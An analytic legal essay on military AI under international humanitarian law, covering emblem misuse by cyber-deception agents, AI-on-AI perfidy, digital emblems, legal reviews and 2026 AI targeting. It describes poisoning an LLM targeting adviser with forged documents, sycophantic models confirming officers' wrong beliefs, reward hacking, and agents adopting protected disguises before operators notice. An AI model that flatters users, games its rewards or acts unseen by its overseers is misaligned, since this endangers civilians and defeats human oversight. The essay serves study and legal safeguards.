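Under Article 37 of AP I, perfidy means inviting an enemy's confidence that the law protects someone, intending to betray that confidence. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary in this way, for example by pretending to surrender and then shooting. Camouflage, decoys and misinformation are lawful ruses. Perfidy rarely matters for a purely defensive agent, because the agent does not kill, injure or capture adversaries. Articles 38 and 39, which cover the misuse of protected and other indicators, do not require any harm.

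| Disguise of a military network | Purely defensive use | Use to kill, injure or capture |
|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Unlawful (Article 38) | Unlawful, and also perfidy if intentional (Article 37) |
| Civilian organisation | Lawful | Perfidy if intentional (Article 37) |
| Enemy network | Unlawful under Article 39(2) if it displays enemy emblems, but customary law may be narrower | Unlawful if it displays enemy emblems (Article 39(2)) |

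In the past, someone always knew about any misuse of the red cross, because a person had to paint it on the truck. An AI agent might display it before its operators notice. Kwik and Wiese conclude that the operators' ignorance makes no legal difference, because the prohibition is absolute. They quote a commentary by Bothe and colleagues, which says improper use breaches Article 38 "whether or not deception was consummated". But this passage only means that the deception need not succeed, and doesn't settle whether someone must have intended it.

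The wording of Article 38(1) better supports Kwik and Wiese's view. Its first sentence prohibits improper use of the red cross and other signs in the Geneva Conventions, without requiring intent. The second sentence covers other protective signs, including the flag of truce and the emblem of cultural property, and prohibits only deliberate misuse. The drafters could have required intent for the red cross too, but did not. By the same reasoning, ignorance could be a defence if the agent had copied the emblem of cultural property instead. Kwik and Wiese do not mention this difference.

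The state would be responsible for the breach, because its armed forces chose to run the agent on their network, but the operator would not be a war criminal. Under Article 85(3)(f), perfidious use of the emblem is a war crime only if it is wilful and causes death or serious injury. The statute of the International Criminal Court also requires death or serious injury. A fake website that only turns hackers away does not cause such harm. The phrase "accidental" war crime in *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), the Asser Institute's summary of the post, is therefore misleading. Operators who find the disguise in their logs and leave it running can no longer plead ignorance, but they still commit no war crime unless someone dies or is seriously injured.

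Kwik and Wiese compare posing as a civilian organisation to camouflage, and think it is permissible when purely defensive. That is correct under Article 37, but the practice may harm other people. If military networks routinely look civilian, attackers have more reason to distrust real civilian ones. Kwik and Wiese also note that a decoy might collect sensitive data from genuine internet users. Posing as a hospital is different, because medical services have their own protection and may display the red cross.

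On a narrow view, the law prohibits enemy disguises only in support of an attack. A broader view also prohibits using them to protect military operations. The broader view is the text of Article 39(2) of AP I, so it binds states that have joined the treaty. The narrow view matters mainly for states outside it, such as the United States. Even the broader rule covers only flags, military emblems, insignia and uniforms, and an agent could imitate an enemy network without displaying any of these.

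### What counts as an indicator online?

A red cross on a fake website is clearly an indicator of protected status. Kwik and Wiese say it is disputed whether a domain name, an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) or metadata could also be one.

Article 44 of the First Geneva Convention restricts the words "Red Cross" as well as the emblem, in peace and war, so it probably covers a domain containing those words. An annex to AP I also recognises radio signals and electronic identification for medical transport, so an indicator need not be visible. But those signals count because states agreed on them, and they have made no such agreement about the ICRC's IP addresses or the typical pattern of its internet traffic. An agent that copied only these might not breach Article 38.

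This gap could grow, because an agent defending against AI attackers has reason to imitate whatever those attackers rely on, even if a person wouldn't recognise it. AI attackers can be misled. In *AgentTrap* (2026), decoys designed by people reduced the success rate of eight AI hacking agents from 95.8% to 79.2%. Kwik and Wiese think it doesn't matter under Article 38 whether the disguise fools a person or a machine, since the misuse is itself the violation. It is less clear whether this is also true of perfidy, which depends on someone's confidence.

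### Can anyone betray a machine's trust?

In a case from Kwik's October 2024 post, Beta's soldiers use patterned sunglasses to fool an autonomous tank into identifying them as ICRC staff, so it lets them walk up and destroy or capture it.

In his article of the same year, Kwik considered two readings. On the first, the tank is an extension of its owner's will, so Beta has fooled the owner. On the second, which he preferred, "adversary" in Article 37 means a human being, and nobody can fool a machine because it only executes its programming. He thought perfidy would be easier to argue if a human operator had called off a strike because the AI reported protected people.

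In June 2026 Kwik co-wrote a post on Articles of War that takes the opposite view, *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, with Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, a doctoral candidate at Monash University. They imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. The enemy's surveillance AI classifies the convoy as medical, and a second system holds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill people. The post argues that a machine has relied on a signal if the signal makes it hold back an otherwise lawful attack, whether or not the machine believes anything. It cites Kwik's earlier article for the gap that a human-only reading would leave, but does not mention that he had preferred that reading.

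White, Kwik and Velenczei's main argument is that if tricking a machine were not perfidy, the armies that programmed their weapons most carefully to spare medics would be the easiest to exploit, and might respond by making their systems ignore protective signals. Some lawyers expect machines to be harder to betray because they feel neither fear nor pity. The three reply that a machine that applies rules consistently is also predictable, and that a trick that works once can be repeated across a whole fleet.

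Kwik's later view is more convincing in the convoy case, although the text of Article 37 favours his earlier one. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing "an adversary", who must be a person, and uses the same word for the one whose confidence the attacker invites. But officers programmed the system to spare medical convoys because they expected medical signals to be genuine, and the attacker exploited that expectation, so the machine itself did not need to be capable of trust.

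The case for perfidy is less convincing for the sunglasses. Their pattern means nothing to a human, so Beta exploits a flaw in the software rather than anyone's trust in a sign. White, Kwik and Velenczei would still call it perfidy if Beta deliberately made the tank classify the wearers as protected and then took advantage of that. But Beta cannot see the tank's internal labels, so its technicians may know only that soldiers who wear the glasses survive. In that case, they did not intend to abuse the ICRC's protection.

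Even if Beta knows exactly how the glasses work, it may not violate Article 37, because destroying or capturing an uncrewed tank does not kill, injure or capture a person. Kwik calls a betrayal that brings only a military advantage "simple perfidy". Article 37 would become relevant if the soldiers then killed the people the tank was guarding. Article 38 may not apply either, since the glasses display no red cross.

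The 2026 post covers only deliberate deception and leaves open what follows if a learning system discovers the trick by itself. According to the post, a state might falsely claim this had happened, and checking the claim would require access to the system and its design history. If the system had displayed the red cross, the state would have breached Article 38 whether or not the system had discovered the trick by itself.

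### Limits on the agent

Kwik and Wiese propose combining reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which people show the system the correct responses. This could teach an agent which domains, signs and IP addresses it must not imitate, while leaving it free to find other defences. They concede that this is difficult because there are so many possible situations and actions.

For an agent with a fixed list of actions, a simpler solution is to mask the invalid ones, as Hicks and colleagues recommend. Developers remove these actions, such as using a Red Cross decoy, from the list so that the agent cannot pick them.

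A language-model agent that writes its own decoys is harder to restrict. It could invent a field hospital or a slightly altered address that isn't on any list. Developers could lower the agent's reward for imitating protected organisations, and *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) describes changing a simulated defender's behaviour by changing its rewards. But a penalty works only on disguises that the scoring program detects, and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* found that reinforcement learning did not correct the models' failures. A separate filter would be safer, especially if a person had to approve every new identity before the agent could show it to outsiders. This would be somewhat slower, but the agent could still isolate an infected machine at once.

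### The digital emblem

Kwik and Wiese also propose that protected organisations adopt a digital sign that is hard to forge. The ICRC has worked on one since 2020 and, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem (ADEM) after nearly four years of consultations. ADEM uses certificates, which are digital statements signed by a recognised authority, so that anyone who finds a marked system can check whether the mark is genuine. Forging a certificate, unlike copying a picture of a red cross, requires the authority's secret key, so Kwik and Wiese think it extremely unlikely that an agent would fake one. They report that ADEM was recently part of an exercise at NATO's cyber defence centre.

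The emblem is not yet in official use. On 9 July 2026 the ICRC launched the project's second phase with partners including Switzerland, Microsoft and the International Telecommunication Union, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). At the launch, the ICRC's director-general, Pierre Krähenbühl, said that no recognised digital emblem existed. The Swiss broadcaster La Télé added in *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) that the prototype still needed testing, standardisation and validation, and that it was undecided who would certify humanitarian organisations. The technical requirements in *Digital Emblems* (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) were also still a draft that month.

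If states wrote the emblem into the law, misusing it would clearly breach the rules, which would settle part of the dispute about online indicators. But a certificate cannot stop an agent from putting an ordinary red cross on a fake website. That trick would fail only if attackers ignored every claim of protection without a certificate, and the law does not allow this, because a hospital is protected for what it does, with or without an emblem. Many hospitals in war zones may not obtain a certificate for years. Until they do, a careful attacker will have to take claims without one seriously, even though some will be false.

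## How should people stay in control of AI that advises them or changes after testing?

Near the end of his October 2024 post on Articles of War, Kwik discusses decision-support systems in which a large language model answers an officer's typed questions. An enemy might poison the model so that it gives biased advice, or use specially written prompts to bring out a particular answer. Since the advice harms nobody until an officer acts on it, Kwik thinks the officer's state of mind may matter legally. He leaves open whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the advice and whether the enemy could foresee that the officer would.

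### The wrong warehouse

Suppose Beta's fighters have hidden rockets in a town that Alpha occupies, and Alpha's officers ask a model where the rockets are. Beta has planted forged delivery notes among the captured documents that the model searches. Because of these notes, the model names a warehouse that actually holds flour for a relief kitchen. An officer orders an air strike that kills twelve people queuing for bread.

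Article 57 required the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target. If Alpha had a drone overhead or a patrol in the next street and the officer used neither, the strike was unlawful, no matter how convincing Beta's forgery was. Reading the delivery notes would have been a weak check, because the model based its answer on them. But if the officer had studied drone footage that showed only men unloading crates at night, and no patrol could get near, following the advice may have been reasonable and the strike lawful.

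Under Kwik's general approach to tricking AI, Beta is also an attacker if it wanted the civilians dead or could reasonably foresee their deaths. Its choice of a relief warehouse suggests that it wanted them dead. Beta may say it only wanted Alpha to waste a bomb, but it could more easily foresee a strike if it knew that Alpha's officers approve the model's suggestions within seconds. That habit also makes it harder for Alpha to argue that its reliance on the model was reasonable. Kwik designed his framework to determine which side has to take precautions, but when advice is corrupted, both sides may often have to.

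### Advice that agrees with the officer

AI advice can also be wrong without enemy interference. In his 2025 journal article *Digital Yes-Men*, Kwik examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to match its user's views even when they are wrong. The Asser Institute attributes this to training. Models learn from human language, which tends to be affirming, and training rewards agreement because the people who rate the models' answers prefer those that agree with them. In the institute's example, a model reports that a target is clear of civilians because the officer wants to hear it, when a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

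Kwik expects sycophancy to strengthen an officer's existing biases in individual decisions and, over time, to lead the whole organisation to trust the system too much. This excessive trust presumably develops because a model that keeps confirming its users' judgement seems reliable.

Kwik recommends better design and user training. Developers can fine-tune a model on conversations in which someone corrects a false assumption, and penalise it for agreeing when the user is wrong. Officers can learn to avoid wording that invites agreement, for instance by asking who is in a building instead of asking the model to confirm that it is empty. He thinks design alone will never eliminate sycophancy, so he also wants procedures that limit the damage when a model gives a sycophantic answer.

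Sycophancy was still a concern in 2026, when Laperruque's *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* raised it about police use of AI and noted documented cases of chatbots amplifying users' delusions. An army would still need to measure sycophancy in its own model, since a rate from civilian chatbots might not apply to target analysis. The army could ask the model the same question several times with a true assumption, a false one and none, and count how often the answer follows the assumption.

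User training is the weaker remedy because it requires officers to watch their wording when they are tired and in a hurry, which is when they are least likely to do so.

### What rules of engagement can do

Armies already use rules of engagement to limit what their own people do with weapons. These orders define when, where and how soldiers may use force. They translate law and policy into short instructions, and soldiers often carry a simplified version on a card. In the Asser Institute's *DILEMA-ELSA Lab Workshop on Rules of Engagement for Military AI* (2024), Kwik and his fellow organisers explained why such rules might suit AI. Many operators will never understand a system's technical weaknesses, but they can follow an order not to use it in conditions where nobody has tested it. Commanders could also forbid its use when time pressure would make people accept its output without thinking.

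In November 2024, fifteen experts were invited to The Hague to draft rules for a fictional case. Kwik, Zwanenburg, Took and Aarts reported the results in the Asser Institute brief *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025). The experts agreed that rules of engagement remain fundamental to military operations, but thought AI may be too complex and unpredictable for the traditional numbered rules. The brief recommends separate directives for AI, adapted to the system and the mission, which drafters can put in whichever kind of military order fits best. The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* (2025) adds that these instructions need the support of thorough risk assessments and continuing operator training.

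Such orders don't work against sycophancy. An officer can obey an order not to use the adviser for targets near a hospital, but an order to ignore it whenever it is only being agreeable is useless, because the officer cannot tell when that is.

Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy is more optimistic in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that rules of engagement can combine legal, political and ethical limits, and that commanders can change them during a mission. The rules could restrict a system to certain areas or tasks, set how closely a person must supervise it, and state when an operator must ask a superior or a lawyer. He would also use them to order a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features. Vestner and the workshop differ less than their conclusions suggest,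 since he also treats rules of engagement as one part of a larger set that includes targeting and tactical directives.

### Why weapons reviews struggle with AI

Article 36 of AP I requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on states outside the treaty, and about whether software that only advises is a "means or method". Some national policies have a similar gap. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy covers weapons but not decision-support systems.

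A legal review works best on something that stays the same, such as a rifle, which will fire in much the same way a year after it passes. But some AI systems keep learning in the field, so their internal settings shift gradually after lawyers have approved them. An army can freeze the model before deployment, which makes it more predictable but less able to adapt to a changing enemy.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and his co-author Nicolò Borgesano suggest that AI should get a new legal review after "significant changes" but not after minor ones. The Tallinn Manual sets this standard for cyber weapons, which armies often modify for each operation. They admit that the line between significant and minor changes is hard to draw. They also recommend Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools as part of planning an operation.

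In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja start from how AI differs from ordinary weapons: it has many military uses, its reliability is hard to test, developers keep updating it, and private companies hold much of the performance data. They advise states to focus less on whether a system is technically a "weapon" and more on whether international law regulates what it does. Legal reviews would then cover many AI systems that advise on targeting.

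### Kwik's iterative assessment

Kwik answers this question in a book chapter rather than in his blog posts. In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) argues that a model's review can become invalid even if the model is frozen, and illustrates this with two invented cases.

In one example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a traditional clothing pattern, seen from a certain angle, confuses the software. The reviewers had tested typical regional clothing but missed this combination of pattern and angle. Several platoons have similar incidents, and each may dismiss its own as a freak accident.

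In the other, officers use a language model to analyse targets. After a month, a non-governmental organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The officers, under pressure, had written their prompts in an urgent tone, and the model had responded by putting speed before accuracy. Kwik calls this sycophancy too, although the model was adapting to the officers' mood rather than endorsing a false belief.

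Both systems were flawed from the start, and only people's knowledge of the flaws changed. Kwik calls this an "epistemic transformation". A rule that requires a new review after significant changes to the software would not have triggered one in either case, so his argument exposes a gap in Vestner and Borgesano's standard. Goussac and Liivoja's approach would help bring the targeting adviser under review, but a single review before deployment would probably still have missed the flaw.

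Kwik therefore proposes "iterative assessment", in which armies carry the lessons of each deployment into the next. It has three parts:

- **Iterative review.** The first legal approval is provisional. Reviewers keep collecting data after deployment and can restrict or withdraw the approval at once.
- **Iterative awareness.** Units track harm to civilians after each use and report it to neighbouring units as well as to their superiors. The system can help by recording its inputs and outputs, like an aircraft's black box.
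- **Proactive response.** Commanders change how they use the system as soon as they have reason to think it is dangerous, without waiting for a full technical explanation.

In the drone case, the platoons could have learned from shared reports that the victims were all local civilians, but not that a clothing pattern was to blame. Kwik thinks a commander could then reasonably ground the drones, use them only after checking that no local civilians are in the area, or keep them for defence where no civilians are present. He thinks it would be unreasonable to fly them just because nobody in sight is wearing distinctive clothes, since the role of clothing is still only a guess. He would withdraw the targeting adviser until it had been tested extensively. Telling officers to avoid urgent words might fix the known fault, but a model that can detect urgency might also react to anger or desperation.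 He is more cautious about user training here than in his article on sycophancy.

Armed forces already have much of this on paper. NATO's targeting cycle, for example, ends with an assessment phase. Kwik writes that in practice armies mostly use it to check whether they hit the target, and seldom record civilian harm properly. Full iterative assessment would also take staff, surveillance aircraft and time away from other operations.

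Kwik presents the framework as best practice, because the text of Article 36 does not clearly require reviews after a state has adopted a weapon. Commanders do have a duty to act once they know of a risk, but this gives armies a reason not to look for one. Kwik accepts that inaction is not unreasonable while the danger remains unknown, and that a commander who did not know of it lacks the state of mind for a crime. An army that never counts its civilian victims would therefore be harder to blame than one that does. Kwik avoids much of this problem by assuming that armies act in good faith. His footnotes contain a better answer: the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) could be read as requiring armies to look for patterns of civilian harm, though he concedes that this reading is permissive.

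### How armies reportedly use AI targeting in 2026

These questions became urgent on 28 February 2026, when the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that Maven also incorporates xAI's model Grok. Human Rights Watch has documented four digital targeting tools that Israel used in Gaza, some based on AI, and describes AI target recognition as shaping the war in Ukraine.

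Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Iran campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reports that an army corps had earlier used Maven to do work with 20 people that took 2,000 people in 2003.

Accounts of the campaign's pace differ. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok. BMJ's *AI warfare demands a new era of humanitarian law* gives roughly 2,000 targets struck in the first four days. The lower figure fits better with Cooper's 11 March briefing, which put the total at 5,500 after a week and a half. Even the lower figure averages about 21 targets an hour. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 an hour.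 At that rate, if a hundred officers shared the checking, each would have six minutes per target.

On the first day of the campaign, a US strike hit a school in Minab and killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. By mid-July the Pentagon had not officially commented on it. According to press reports, AI played a part in the operation, but Woodcock and Dorsey think the underlying error was probably older. Intelligence staff reportedly knew that parts of the target database were out of date, and someone had questioned the school's classification years before. A former analyst said in a documentary that colleagues routinely warned their superiors about records that no one had reviewed for years.

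If this is accurate, Minab was not an accident in Kwik's sense. His chapter criticises armies for describing harm as accidental when it results from systemic faults such as outdated intelligence. The reports also leave unclear how much difference AI made. An officer with a paper list could have bombed the same school, although a slower process might have left more time for someone to notice the error.

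### Halting AI targeting or applying existing law

Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British campaign group Article 36 (which shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews), similarly calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until they have agreed on new rules. The rules would prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people keep their personal data out of targeting systems, and require states to disclose how they use such systems and what harm results. The group cites wars in which the use of AI has so far coincided with more attacks and little human scrutiny, in response to those who expect AI to spare civilians.

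Kwik works with existing law and would judge systems case by case. This can still mean banning a particular system, and he writes that refusing to authorise a risky one is the most effective safeguard. He and Human Rights Watch differ mainly over how much an army must know before it first uses a system. Kwik accepts that reviewers may approve one provisionally if they have tested it properly and reasonably believe it is lawful. Human Rights Watch replies that armies must not use the battlefield to learn how a system behaves, and that withdrawing it after it fails is not enough.

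Woodcock and Dorsey raise a deeper problem for Kwik. Woodcock is his colleague at the Asser Institute and co-edited the book that contains the published version (2026) of his chapter. The two lawyers argue that the targeting rules assume that someone has the time and information to doubt a target. AI reduces both, because it produces suggestions faster than people can check them and presents them in fluent language that hides weak sources. Officers then approve suggestions instead of investigating them. The law judges officers by what a reasonable commander would have done, so if every commander works at this speed, hasty approval may start to look reasonable.

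This matters for nearly everything Kwik proposes, because he asks whether an officer reasonably followed corrupted advice and whether a commander reasonably responded to a known fault. If the standard for a reasonable commander becomes less demanding, his tests protect fewer people, even if the law stays the same. His reporting system could slow that decline by showing how many civilians the faster process kills, but only if armies collect the figures and act on them.

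Human Rights Watch proposes a remedy within existing law, under which an army that chooses a faster method could not use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions. Kwik could adopt this principle without changing his framework. Incoming missiles may leave an officer only seconds to decide, but when the targets are a list of fixed buildings, the army usually decides how much time the officer has.

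The moratorium is harder to reconcile with his work. Human Rights Watch would lift it only after states had, among other things, required every system to be predictable, reliable and explainable. Kwik argues that modern AI will always have some hidden faults, particularly in war, where conditions vary endlessly and enemies look for weaknesses. If he is right, applying those requirements strictly would make the moratorium a permanent ban on systems like the ones used in Iran. If they were applied more loosely, states would have to agree on how much unpredictability to accept, and civilians would bear the remaining risk.
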